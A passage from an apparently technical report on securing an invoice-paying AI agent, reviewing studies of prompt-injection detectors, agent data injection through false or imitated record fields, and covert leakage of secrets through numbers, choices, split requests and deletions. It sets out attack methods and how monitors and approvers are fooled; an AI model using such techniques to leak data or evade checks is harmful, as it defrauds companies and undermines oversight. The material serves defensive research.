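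Liu's measurements suggest that detectors would stop fewer tasks than they would if their errors were independent. AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs, so with independent errors, PIGuard's false-alarm rate of 29.5% per output would have stopped about 70% of tasks, but the measured figure was 59.8%. For ProtectAI v2 on τ-bench, with about 2.3 outputs per task, the same calculation gives 92%, against a measured 80.3%. Part of the gap comes from differences in task length, but false alarms probably also cluster, since a detector that flags one confirmation message is likely to flag similar ones.

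Clustering would stop fewer tasks, but the same few suppliers could have their invoices held every month. The company can process each invoice as a separate task, so that an alarm delays one payment instead of the whole batch. This is worth doing even with a good detector, because at Horizon-Labs' τ-bench rate of 0.7%, a task with 20 independent outputs would still stop 13% of the time.

### What the detectors had learned

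PIGuard's training data helps explain its results. Liu searched the published training sets of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs for text from the benchmarks, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. PIGuard's set contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including complete emails, tables and programming answers. None of BIPIA's test attacks appeared in it. But BIPIA's training and test attacks come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of document, so PIGuard was trained on material very similar to the test.

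PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those carrying one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for the small difference to mean anything, but a large benefit from training on the attack text should have shown up. Horizon-Labs' developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no text from any of the benchmarks' attacks in that data, although the search could only find exact copies.

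Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) recommended PIGuard after testing it on BIPIA's emails and tables. The test data overlapped with PIGuard's training data. The attacks also came from BIPIA and the harmless examples from a different dataset, so a detector could score well by telling the two datasets apart.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this kind of shortcut can inflate a score. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, and scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item. For one model, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the gap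 ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Another classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time, so the shortcut was readily available.

Training on agent data only partly explains how well a detector performs. Sheltron's developers say they trained it on agent data, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 models did much better there without any such training, according to their documentation. Liu points out that AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands addressed to the model, much like the direct attacks in older training sets. A detector that recognises that style can do well on AgentDojo but may miss an instruction written in ordinary business language in a supplier's note.

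Changing the format mainly reduces false alarms. Removing field names cut PIGuard's false alarms on AgentDojo to a third, as described earlier, and removing markup from software documentation cut them from 24.6% to 5.6%. Both changes take little work and are worth making if a company already uses one of these detectors, but they don't make a poor detector good. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard without field names still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%.

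### Faulty calls and skill with structured data

A filter on outgoing calls has to detect more than injections, because a call can be wrong without one. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* also tested two small judging models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, on 13,054 conversations that each contained a correct or faulty tool call. The models were prompted to check whether the tool existed, whether the call had enough arguments and whether it suited the user's request. FlowJudge had an F1 score of 0.09 and GLIDER 0.38, out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

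With three worked examples in the prompt, FlowJudge reached 0.5, but its verdicts on individual calls varied between runs, with agreement of about 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was hard for these models, which were not designed to judge tool calls. It was also partly unnecessary, since ordinary code can check whether a tool exists and whether its required arguments are present. A judging model is needed only to decide whether the call suits the request.

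Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, ran a broader test. They began with records of multi-step tasks that five models had completed correctly. A program then altered one detail and cut off the record at that step, so that the filter had to judge a call before it ran. The alterations covered twelve kinds of problem, with 90 records for each:

- Two kinds were injections, in a tool's description or its output.
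- Three were leaks of personal data, credentials or internal data.
- Five were errors such as an invented tool or argument.
- Two were inconsistencies in the tools' own definitions.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised safety filters. When the question was simply whether a record was safe, the models tended to fail in one of two ways. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, flagged about 14% of the altered records and passed 98% of the unaltered ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash flagged 73% and passed only 39%. Both come out at about 56% when the two rates are averaged, and guessing would give 50%. (These figures average the twelve categories directly, because the overall averages for unsafe records in the paper appear to include the unaltered records too.)

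The form of the question made a large difference for some models. Qwen3-14B passed only 10% of the unaltered records in a yes-or-no test, even when given a description of the risks. When it was asked to choose among four broad types of problem and "benign", it passed 84% of the unaltered records and correctly classified 83% of the altered ones. This was the best result in the study, but several other models did no better with the broad categories than with a yes-or-no question.

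Chen and colleagues conclude that a filter's success depends more on skill with structured data than on safety training. On a scale from −1 to 1, TraceSafe scores had a correlation of 0.80 with scores on a test of spotting false statements in text based on structured records, and 0.63 with scores on a coding benchmark. The correlation was only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving harmful answers.

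These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper doesn't report confidence intervals or how many models each correlation includes. If each includes the 13 general-purpose models, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.94 for the first correlation and from −0.52 to 0.58 for the last. Four of those models are from the Qwen3 family, so they aren't really independent observations. The paper also doesn't specify which form of the question the correlations use, which matters because Qwen3-14B is near the bottom in one form and at the top in another.

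A bigger problem is that seven of TraceSafe's twelve categories are errors in calls or tool definitions, which by design favours models that are good at checking structured data. Jailbreak resistance is also a poor stand-in for training a model to recognise attacks on another system, because it measures whether the model itself refuses harmful requests. Generally more capable models may also do better at both structured data and TraceSafe, without one skill causing the other.

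The correlation doesn't show that training a filter on more structured data would help it catch more injections, although it is still plausible that a filter has to understand a JSON record before it can find a subtle problem in it. Testing the effect of such training would require training the same model with and without structured data, then comparing how well the two versions detect the same attacks in prose and in records.

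### Harmful wording and embedded instructions

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested whether detectors respond to harmful wording or to the presence of an instruction inside a document. Some instructions had harmful wording, while others were worded harmlessly but changed what the model was supposed to do, for example by making it answer in another language. Biswas gave three detectors each instruction both by itself and at the end of a document. A detector that recognises indirect injection should score the instruction higher when it is in a document, because it is more suspicious there than in a user's own prompt.

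The table shows the average scores, where 1 means certainly an attack.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content, not to the structure of an injection. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model fits this description well. ProtectAI v2 doesn't, since it scored the harmless wording more than twice as high as the harmful wording when each appeared alone. Its score also depended heavily on the surrounding text. An ordinary document lowered the score, but meaningless filler of the same length did not, so length wasn't the cause. The safer conclusion is that none of the three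 detectors gave a high score to a harmlessly worded instruction inside a document.

This is a serious weakness for payments. A request to use a different bank account is dangerous only because the agent can act on it. The request contains no harmful words, and honest suppliers sometimes change banks.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed these detectors. When Biswas set each threshold on ordinary prompts, the detectors missed between 69% and 97% of the embedded instructions that changed the model's task. With thresholds reset to give 1% false positives on harmless documents, they missed between 96% and 100%. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B ranked attacks above harmless documents much more reliably, with an AUC of 0.91, but it still missed 80.5% of attacks at the threshold chosen on prompts. A better threshold might help the judge, though perhaps not by much. Liu's judge, which used the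 same model with a different question, caught only 14.9% of BIPIA's attacks at 1% false positives.

Sending borderline cases to a person wouldn't help much either. The attacks that the three detectors missed had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, so they looked safe rather than borderline. Many of them also worked when Biswas ran the injections on two small language models. The missed attacks succeeded about as often as the ones that ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had caught.

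The experiment tested a narrow range of inputs. All the documents came from BIPIA, the instruction was always at the end, and half of the inputs were no longer than 19 tokens, which is much shorter than a real invoice. Still, Liu's results support the same conclusion. Apart from PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, no detector or judge caught more than 39% of the BIPIA injections with instructions for a harmless, unrelated task.

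Whether those count as failures depends on what a filter is for. Liu treats them as missed attacks. Biswas excluded requests such as book recommendations from the test because a detector may be right to score them low. For the invoice agent, it seems reasonable to tolerate a stray request for a book recommendation if the filter reliably stops instructions that affect payments or private data. But a filter that checks only the text has no obvious way to identify which harmless-looking instructions would affect them.

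### The case for using a detector

The best recent detectors catch far more attacks than older ones. In Liu's tests, the strongest detector from 2023 caught 23.4% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and Horizon-Labs caught 82.2%. At their default thresholds, Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both Prompt Guard 2 models caught more than half of the attacks on each of the two agent benchmarks while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless outputs. Wolf Defender's AgentDojo score deserves some caution, because its developers evaluated it on related attacks and haven't published its training data. Even so, the two benchmarks gave similar results for these four detectors, despite using different tools, attacks and data formats.

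All four detectors are small enough that checking every tool output takes little compute. They are probably most useful against unsophisticated attacks, such as a familiar injection that someone sends to thousands of companies at once. Removing most of these leaves fewer cases for other defences and for the people who approve payments.

The attacks in these benchmarks don't adapt to the detector, so Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adjusted to each one. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. The company therefore can't assume that a detector that scores 82% on AgentDojo will stop 82% of deliberate attempts to redirect its money.

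False-alarm rates don't depend on the attacker, so the company can measure them more reliably. It can replay a few months of past invoices through the filter, including the lookups the agent makes for each one, and count how many payments the filter would have stopped. It needs to check those invoices for fraud first, or a correct alarm may look like a false one.

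## False values that contain no instruction

A thief can divert a company's money with an invoice that contains no instruction to the agent. The agent already has orders to pay invoices, so a false account number is enough. People fall for this too. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a business contact to get a payment. IC3, the FBI's centre for complaints about internet crime, puts losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025.

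### Commands, false values and misread structure

The detectors in the previous section look for attacks that contain a command, such as a note ordering the agent to pay a different account.

A false value has the right type and format but is wrong. If the bank account field contains the number of an account that the attacker opened, the record still passes validation, because any real account number has correct check digits. The note can be the usual remark about paper and toner. In a similar example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the agent's plan for paying an invoice is correct, but the money goes to the attacker.

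A model misreads structure when it mistakes an outsider's text for data from a trusted source. Suppose a company's invoice tool adds two fields to each record, the supplier's account on file and a manager's approval. The supplier can't write to either field, but the model may mistake part of the supplier's note for one of them. A JSON parser wouldn't, because it follows exact rules about where each field ends, while the model has to infer the boundaries.

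Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, define the difference between commands and misread structure formally. They divide what the model receives into instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. Trusted data is what the tool or agent generates by its own logic, such as the sender's address on an email. Untrusted data is anything an attacker can control, such as the email's body. The attacker adds text A to U. A command succeeds if the model responds almost as it would if A were part of its instructions:

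LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

An attack through misread structure succeeds if the model responds almost as it would if A were trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

A false account number can cause harm without either kind of confusion. The model can correctly read it as the account number on the invoice and still pay the wrong account.

Limiting the agent's tools does little against false values. *AttriGuard*, a 2026 paper on injection defences, separates attacks that need extra tools from those that only change the arguments of calls the task already requires. The second kind is generally harder to stop, and the invoice agent needs its payment tool.

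### What a value can't reveal

Suppose an invoice from Northfield, a paper supplier, lists a new account number. Northfield may have just changed banks, or the account may belong to a thief. The invoice is identical in both cases, so a filter that reads only the invoice must give it the same score. It will either block a legitimate payment or allow the theft. More training can't fix this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases.

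Text filters also can't determine who wrote a value from its wording. A statement that a manager has approved a payment is good evidence if the approval system produced it but worthless if the supplier did, even when the wording is the same. Code can reliably identify the tool and field each value came from only before the record becomes part of the prompt.

A filter can still pick up clues. Text that imitates a database record looks odd in a note about toner, and Choi and colleagues suggest training classifiers to recognise such imitations. An account in an unexpected country might also be worth checking. But these clues show only that something is unusual, and some honest invoices are unusual too.

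Filters built to find attacks on a model can also miss an openly stated payment problem. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested the security scanner garak on a sentence in which an agent planned to split a payment into three to stay under a spending limit. Garak's jailbreak detectors scored that sentence 0.0 and a standard jailbreak 1.0. The detectors worked as designed, since evading a payment limit isn't a jailbreak.

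### The agent data injection study

Choi and colleagues tested existing defences against attacks that exploit misread structure. Each attack places text in a field that an outsider can write to, and the text imitates data that only the tool or agent should produce. They added 108 such data attacks to AgentDojo, using 96 of its user tasks, and ran its 935 instruction attacks for comparison. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the tools returned JSON instead of AgentDojo's usual YAML.

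Without any added defence, only two of the 935 instruction attacks (0.2%) succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the data attacks. GPT-5.2's training seems to have made it good at ignoring these instructions but not at telling whose data it is reading.

The table shows how many data attacks succeeded against each defence. The counts follow from the reported percentages.

| Defence | What it does | Successful data attacks, out of 108 |
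|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 53 (49.1%) |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies incoming text | 54 (50.0%) |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a judging model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request | 49 (45.4%) |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside data | 44 (40.7%) |
| Randomised field names | Adds unpredictable characters to each field name | 31 (28.7%) |
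| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted data in a quarantined model | 27 (25.0%) |
| CaMeL, normal | Also checks where each value came from | 25 (23.1%) |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 24 (22.2%) |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks implicit flows | 0 (0%) |

Prompt Guard 2, one of the better detectors in Liu's comparison, flagged none of the 108 data attacks. It flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. It might be more useful against commands that an attacker has adapted to the model, which this test didn't include.

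AlignmentCheck did little better because the agent's actions matched the request. When a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the agent makes a payment, so AlignmentCheck has no mismatch to flag. It allowed 94 of the attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14. The other 13 referrals gave unrelated reasons, which could easily lead the reviewer to look in the wrong place and approve the action.

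Human approval has a similar weakness if the approver relies on the agent's explanation. Choi and colleagues also attacked three commercial coding agents, which asked for the user's permission before merging a harmful change. The agents showed the user reasoning based on their misreading, so the change appeared safe. Someone who approves payments should therefore see the account number and the supplier's record directly from the company's systems, not in the agent's summary.

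IsolateGPT protects the order of the steps but not the data that passes between them. Progent stopped more attacks, but only where its rules restricted the argument the attacker had corrupted. Utility was 81.4% with Progent and 86.5% for the undefended agent.

Without a policy, CaMeL prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, but the quarantined model can misread a record and return the wrong value. The normal version should have caught many such values by their labels, but Choi and colleagues found a bug in the code. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool output, the value lost the label marking it as untrusted, so the policy let it through. The researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% figure therefore fairly measures the software they tested, but it is weak evidence of how a corrected version would perform.

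Strict CaMeL stopped every data attack, and no other defence in the study came close to doing so. But it completed only about 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks (36.5%), while the undefended agent completed about 83. Some attacks may have failed because the agent stopped before it could do any harm. The result also depended on good policies, which the researchers had extended to cover unsafe data in the agent's final answer.

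Only 9 of the study's 108 data attacks were in AgentDojo's banking setting, so the overall rates may not apply to payments. The attacker also has to know how the agent lays out its data, which a supplier may find hard to learn about an in-house system. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so newer models may misread records less often. But in a separate test without an agent, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON records.

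### Removing special characters and randomising field names

The separate test also measured two defences that change the text before it reaches the model. One removes punctuation that could make an outsider's text look like part of a record's structure. A filter for an ordinary parser can target the few characters the parser treats as special. Choi and colleagues had to remove a much wider range of characters because a model identifies structure partly by appearance.

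This reduced the success rate on JSON records to between 0% and 3.0%. But the models' accuracy on harmless records fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, because web addresses, file paths and other useful text contain the same characters. An invoice note might lose part of an order reference or the link to a delivery record. The company could remove the characters only from fields that don't need them, but that wouldn't solve the problem for the note, which sometimes does.

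The other defence adds a random suffix to each genuine field name and tells the model to trust only names with that suffix. An outsider can't predict the suffix, so an imitation field has the wrong name. In the test without an agent, this also reduced the attack's success rate on JSON records to 3.0% or less, with little or no loss of accuracy for most models.

Randomised names worked less well inside an agent, where 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. The remaining attacks added a false entry to a list that the agent had to process as a whole. If an employee asks how much the company owes Northfield, the agent may add up every amount that looks like an entry. It doesn't need to find one particular field, so it has little reason to check each name. Ordinary code could avoid this mistake by calculating the total from the parsed list, where the false entry is only text inside another field.

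Random field names add little overhead, and utility was still 83.3% with them, so they may be worth using in records that mix trusted and untrusted fields. They don't protect prose, Markdown or the text of a PDF, which have no field names to change. They also don't protect against a false account number in the genuine bank account field.

### Checking values against an independent record

A company can't verify an account number from the invoice alone, but it can store each supplier's bank account number when it first approves the supplier. Before each payment, ordinary code compares the stored number with the one on the invoice and holds the payment if they differ. A stricter design always pays the stored account and uses the number on the invoice only to flag a possible problem.

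Misread structure also has much less effect if code reads both numbers from parsed records. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses a related method for payments, emails and shared files. Its program collects account numbers and addresses from typed fields before the tool output becomes text. With a few exceptions, it allows an action only if the destination came from one of those fields or from the user's request. Across 2,847 runs with AgentDojo's standard attack, no injection redirected an action to the attacker. One version let a judging model reconsider refused actions and did not filter the incoming text. When the user asked the agent to "pay the bill", the judge approved the attacker's account.

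Those runs tested commands, not false values in typed fields. Lim and colleagues' guarantee for their check assumes that the attacker can write only free text. On an invoice, the supplier fills in the bank account field, so a developer who treats that field as a trusted source would admit the attacker's account. Lim and colleagues also tested an attacker who controlled a typed field, the sender's address on an email. Their system blocked all 126 attacks, but only one of them had worked on the undefended agent, so the test provides little evidence either way. For invoices, the list of permitted accounts should come from the company's supplier database.

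The comparison also needs a rule for missing records. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents consult company records before acting. In 27 tasks with six models, the agents took a restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that they didn't have permission, and in 10.3% when the deciding evidence was missing. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 failures with missing evidence, and outside those tasks the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Leaving this decision to code is still safer, because code can refuse every payment to a supplier with no stored account.

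Honest suppliers sometimes change banks, so a mismatch shouldn't lead to permanent refusal. *Distance from the Truth*, a 2026 paper on checking merchants, describes a fictional process for changing a merchant's payout account. The new account stays inactive until the company has current evidence for it and a second authorised person has approved the change. The approval applies only to that account, so substituting another one invalidates it. The invoice company could use the same process and confirm the change by calling a phone number it already has, since the attacker may also have written the phone number on the new invoice.

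Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes another check, which banks provide for transfers in euros. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account match, and the reply is a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible". This could expose an account in a stranger's name even when the supplier is new and the company has no account on file. The check can't show that the company owes the money, and a thief with an account in a similar name might produce a close match. The agent's code should hold the payment unless the reply is a full match.

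### What an independent record can't cover

Comparing the account on an invoice with a stored one helps only if attackers can't change the stored one. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves the details of a malicious invoice on Monday and uses them on Tuesday, when the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. By then, the false account comes from the agent's own memory and may look like an established fact. If the company updates its supplier database automatically from invoices, the database is no longer an independent check on them.

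The rules for handling a mismatch also need protection. In one *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) task, an agent checks invoices against supplier records and purchase orders. The attack leaves the user's request unchanged but alters the agent's local guidance so that real account mismatches appear to have an innocent explanation. Correct records don't help if the agent dismisses the mismatches it finds. A fixed rule in code that the agent can't edit is harder to undermine this way.

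A payment can also go to an approved account and still be wrong. *ActWithin* (2026) considers a finance agent that has to make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an original and an alternative recipient for each payment, and later decides to use the alternative for the largest one. Until the settlement service can verify that decision, a compromised agent can send the 12 units to the original recipient. The recipient, amount and signature match an approved transfer, but the transfer isn't part of the current plan. The invoice company faces a simpler version of this problem when a supplier sends the same bill twice. Its code has to check both where the money is going and whether the company has already paid the invoice.

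A genuine supplier may also charge too much. Srivastava and Paul tested a set of fraud detectors on simulated payments by agents, with prices based on real services. The detectors flagged 3% of the cases in which a genuine seller overcharged and 6% of those in which the payee was substituted, compared with 6.5% of harmless sessions. There were only about 35 cases of each kind of fraud, so the exact detection rates are uncertain. Overcharging was hard to detect because honest prices also varied. The overcharges ranged from 1.15 to 1.70 times the quoted price, but 14.6% of honest purchases also cost more than 1.15 times the quote.

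The invoice company has better evidence, because a purchase order usually fixes the price in advance. Code can compare the invoice with the order and hold any invoice that exceeds it by more than a small tolerance. This check doesn't cover padded delivery charges, goods that never arrived or work with no agreed price, so someone has to ask the employee who placed the order about those. The median payment that Srivastava and Paul measured was $0.007, and a human review would have cost about a dollar, 143 times as much. A review at that price is easy to justify for an invoice of 2,480.

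## How secrets can leave through numbers, choices and call patterns

An agent that pays every invoice correctly can still leak confidential data. The invoice agent reads purchase records that suppliers aren't allowed to see, and it posts reports to a portal that suppliers read. It might report that Northfield's invoice is under review and due in 43 days. That report would look normal even if an injected instruction had made the agent choose the number 43 to encode part of a password.

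### What pattern matchers find

Pattern matchers find confidential data in three main ways. A regular expression describes a format, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. A checksum then removes many false alarms. For example, the last digit of a card number is calculated from the other fifteen, so only one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes. For secrets without a fixed format, the matcher can compare outgoing text with a list of exact values, such as the company's own passwords.

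These methods work only if the value leaves in close to its original form. An account number written out in words has no digits to match. A price in the purchase records might reach a competitor as "about a tenth below your offer", which reveals the price without repeating it. A matcher can reverse a few common encodings before it searches, but it can't cover every way of restating a fact.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, manually checked 200 outputs from their attacks on agents and found that 100 leaked private information. Exact matching found 88 of these leaks and missed the other 12, which conveyed the information in different words. The matching searched for private items that were already known, so a general-purpose matcher would probably miss more.

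The same study tested whether agents put private data into the arguments of tool calls when an attacker asks them to. At least one private item leaked in 27% to 31% of attempts on three models, 99% on GPT-4o and 100% on DeepSeek. When the researchers removed the wording that asked for the data, the rate fell below 3% for all five models, so ordinary work rarely caused a leak. The attacker wrote to the agent directly and the private store held only five items, so the rates may differ for an instruction hidden in an invoice.

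Splitting a secret also makes it harder for a text filter to match. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, summarise web pages that contained planted instructions to send private data to an outside address. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak. In half of the 480 runs, the instructions were to spread the data over four requests. The first request contained recognisable private data in 96.7% of runs without splitting and 26.3% of runs with it.

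However, splitting made the attack less reliable. At least one request reached the attacker in 99% of the unsplit runs and 77% of the split ones, and the second figure includes runs in which only some of the pieces arrived. The leak rates for split runs also contain an error, because the reported rate for the first three requests together (15.8%) is lower than the rate for the first request alone, which is impossible.

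Lan and colleagues also tested two content filters. One searched for words such as "password", and the other blocked random-looking strings. No data got out in 30 runs with either filter, but these runs used only the attack that sends the secret in one piece. The second filter ignored values of ten characters or fewer, so it would miss a four-character piece of a key. The filters also seemed to reduce how often the model attempted a request, which is odd because they run after the model has written it.

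### The capacity of a field

A company can also calculate how much information an output could carry, whatever code the agent uses. A field with N available values has a capacity of at most

C = log₂ N bits

and reaches that maximum when all N values are equally available. A Boolean carries up to 1 bit, and an enum with eight choices carries up to 3. If the agent can choose several fields independently, their capacities add, because the numbers of possibilities multiply:

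log₂(N₁ × N₂) = log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂

Capacities add across repeated calls in the same way. Where the rules forbid some combinations, only the permitted ones count.

Suppose the secret is a random 128-bit encryption key. The table shows how many fields it would take to carry the whole key.

| Field | Available values | Bits per field | Minimum fields for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 | 1 | 128 |
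| Enum with eight choices | 8 | 3 | 43 |
| Amount from 0 to 1,000,000 cents | 1,000,001 | 19.93 | 7 |
| The same amount in whole hundreds of euros | 101 | 6.66 | 20 |

These figures come from upper bounds on the channel's capacity, not from measured attacks. The agent could reach them only if it encoded the key without a mistake and the recipient knew the code. The agent in *Silent Egress* became less reliable with only four pieces.

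But an attacker may not need every bit. Someone who has 100 bits of the key has about 268 million (2²⁸) possibilities left, which a computer can try quickly if it can test guesses by itself. Many business secrets are also much smaller than a key. For example, one Boolean can reveal whether the company is about to drop Northfield as a supplier.

If the reporting tool has eight statuses and a day count from 0 to 90, then with the Boolean there are 8 × 91 × 2 = 1,456 possible reports. Each report can carry about 10.5 bits, so 13 reports could carry the key.

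### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. The invoice company has much the same problem with its agent, because it needs the agent's work but can't rely on the agent's choices once an outsider has influenced them.

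In one of Lampson's examples, a program can leak a customer's data by encoding it in the bill for the service, because the program's owner has to receive a copy. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A narrow schema limits the leak from the reporting tool in the same way, and 10.5 bits per report is within that range.

Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel. He used "covert channel" for channels not intended for communication at all, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed. Later authors use the term more broadly. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026), of the software company Enclawed, applies it to data hidden inside an ordinary message, and uses "side channel" for leaks through the timing, size or order of messages.

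Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into the channel. Lampson pointed out that customers can even write their own bills, as they do with purchase orders. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer calculates the total, and the vendor can refuse the order. Since full control may take a lot of resources, Lampson suggested that customers who can accept some leakage limit the channel's capacity instead.

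### Average leakage and the chance of a correct guess

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's public output reveals about its secret input. By 2009, researchers were settling on an average as the standard measure. They calculated the attacker's uncertainty before and after seeing the output, using Shannon entropy, and took the difference as the leakage. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, showed with two short programs that this average can hide a serious risk. For a random 128-bit secret, they work as follows:

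- One program publishes the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints the number 1.
- The other program always publishes the last 17 bits.

The divisibility program reveals the entire secret one time in eight. With the other program, an attacker who has seen the output still has only a 1 in 2¹¹¹ chance of guessing the rest. Yet average leakage makes the other program look slightly worse, at 17 bits compared with about 16.2 for the divisibility program.

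Smith proposed measuring V, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. In bits, the leakage is then

leakage = log₂(V after the output ÷ V before the output)

where the chance after the output is an average over all possible outputs. By this measure, the divisibility program leaks about 125 bits and the other still leaks 17.

If the secret is uniformly random and the same secret always gives the same output, Smith's leakage equals log₂ of the number of possible outputs, which is the capacity formula. Otherwise, capacity is still an upper limit, because an output with N possible values can't multiply the chance of a correct guess by more than N. Ten bits can therefore multiply that chance by at most 1,024. This increase hardly matters for a 128-bit key, but it could give an attacker about a one in ten chance of guessing a random four-digit code.

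*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) argues that which program is riskier depends on which secrets are likely. If the company's keys were never divisible by eight, for instance, the divisibility program would reveal nothing. This is a fair objection to ranking programs by one number. But capacity is still useful because it doesn't depend on the distribution of secrets, which a company rarely knows for everything it wants to protect.

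*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes a later generalisation, g-leakage, which scores each guess by its value to the attacker, so a near miss can count as a partial success. The measure suits prices because a competitor who learns a price to within 2% has most of what it wants.

Smith also found that repeated one-bit answers can reveal very different amounts of information. A password check reveals only whether one guess is right, so k checks can separate the possible secrets into at most k + 1 groups. A comparison reveals whether the secret is higher or lower than the guess, so k comparisons can separate them into 2ᵏ groups. If the portal shows when an invoice exceeds the approved price, a supplier could resubmit the invoice with different amounts and find any approved price between 0 and 1,000,000 cents in 20 attempts, without injecting anything. Allowing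 only three submissions per order would stop the search early, although a supplier who made three honest mistakes would have to phone.

### Leaks through what an agent leaves unchanged

An agent can also leak a secret without writing it. Shim, Karim and colleagues tested three ways for an outsider to get private facts through ordinary-looking requests in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026). In one, the outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented records about a person and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The entries that remain are the true ones, but the agent has written nothing confidential for a pattern matcher to find. Each entry reveals up to one bit, so a page with 20 entries can confirm or rule out 20 guesses.

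In another attack, the outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, so the disclosure looks like teamwork. In the last attack, an email tells the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

The researchers ran each attack three times in 105 scenarios. One defence was a detailed prompt that required the agent to check identity and consent before answering any request for information. Earlier attacks had extracted at most 3.0% of the private items from agents with this prompt. The deletion attack extracted 75.6%, the shared-document attack 52.2% and the two-channel attack 43.8%. The agents often didn't recognise these tasks as requests for information, so they didn't start the checks.

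FlowSeal, the researchers' own defence, reduced the three rates to 2.3%, 0.5% and 2.2%. It puts code between the agent and its tools and records which private data the agent has read. Before the agent writes to an outsider, a separate model compares the proposed text with those records and allows or blocks it. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so the outsider can't use the conversation to mislead it.

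Much of the protection depends on that model's judgment. Replacing the model with automatic approval raised leakage in the shared-document attack from 0.5% to 24.9%. With automatic refusal, leakage was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks.

With the model in place, agents using FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. When the owner of the data was willing to share it, the agents shared only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% for four prompt-based defences, partly because they asked for consent less often. A company would have to weigh this lost sharing against the leaks prevented, since suppliers are entitled to some of the information they ask for.

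The study excludes prompt injection, so its leak rates don't cover agents following planted instructions. Shim and colleagues also mention, but don't test, an attack that splits one fact across several harmless-looking messages. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leakage from the deletion attack from 34.7% to zero. But that trial counted only facts that appeared word for word in the agent's writing, which is a poor measure of a leak by omission.

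### Limits on what can leave, and their costs

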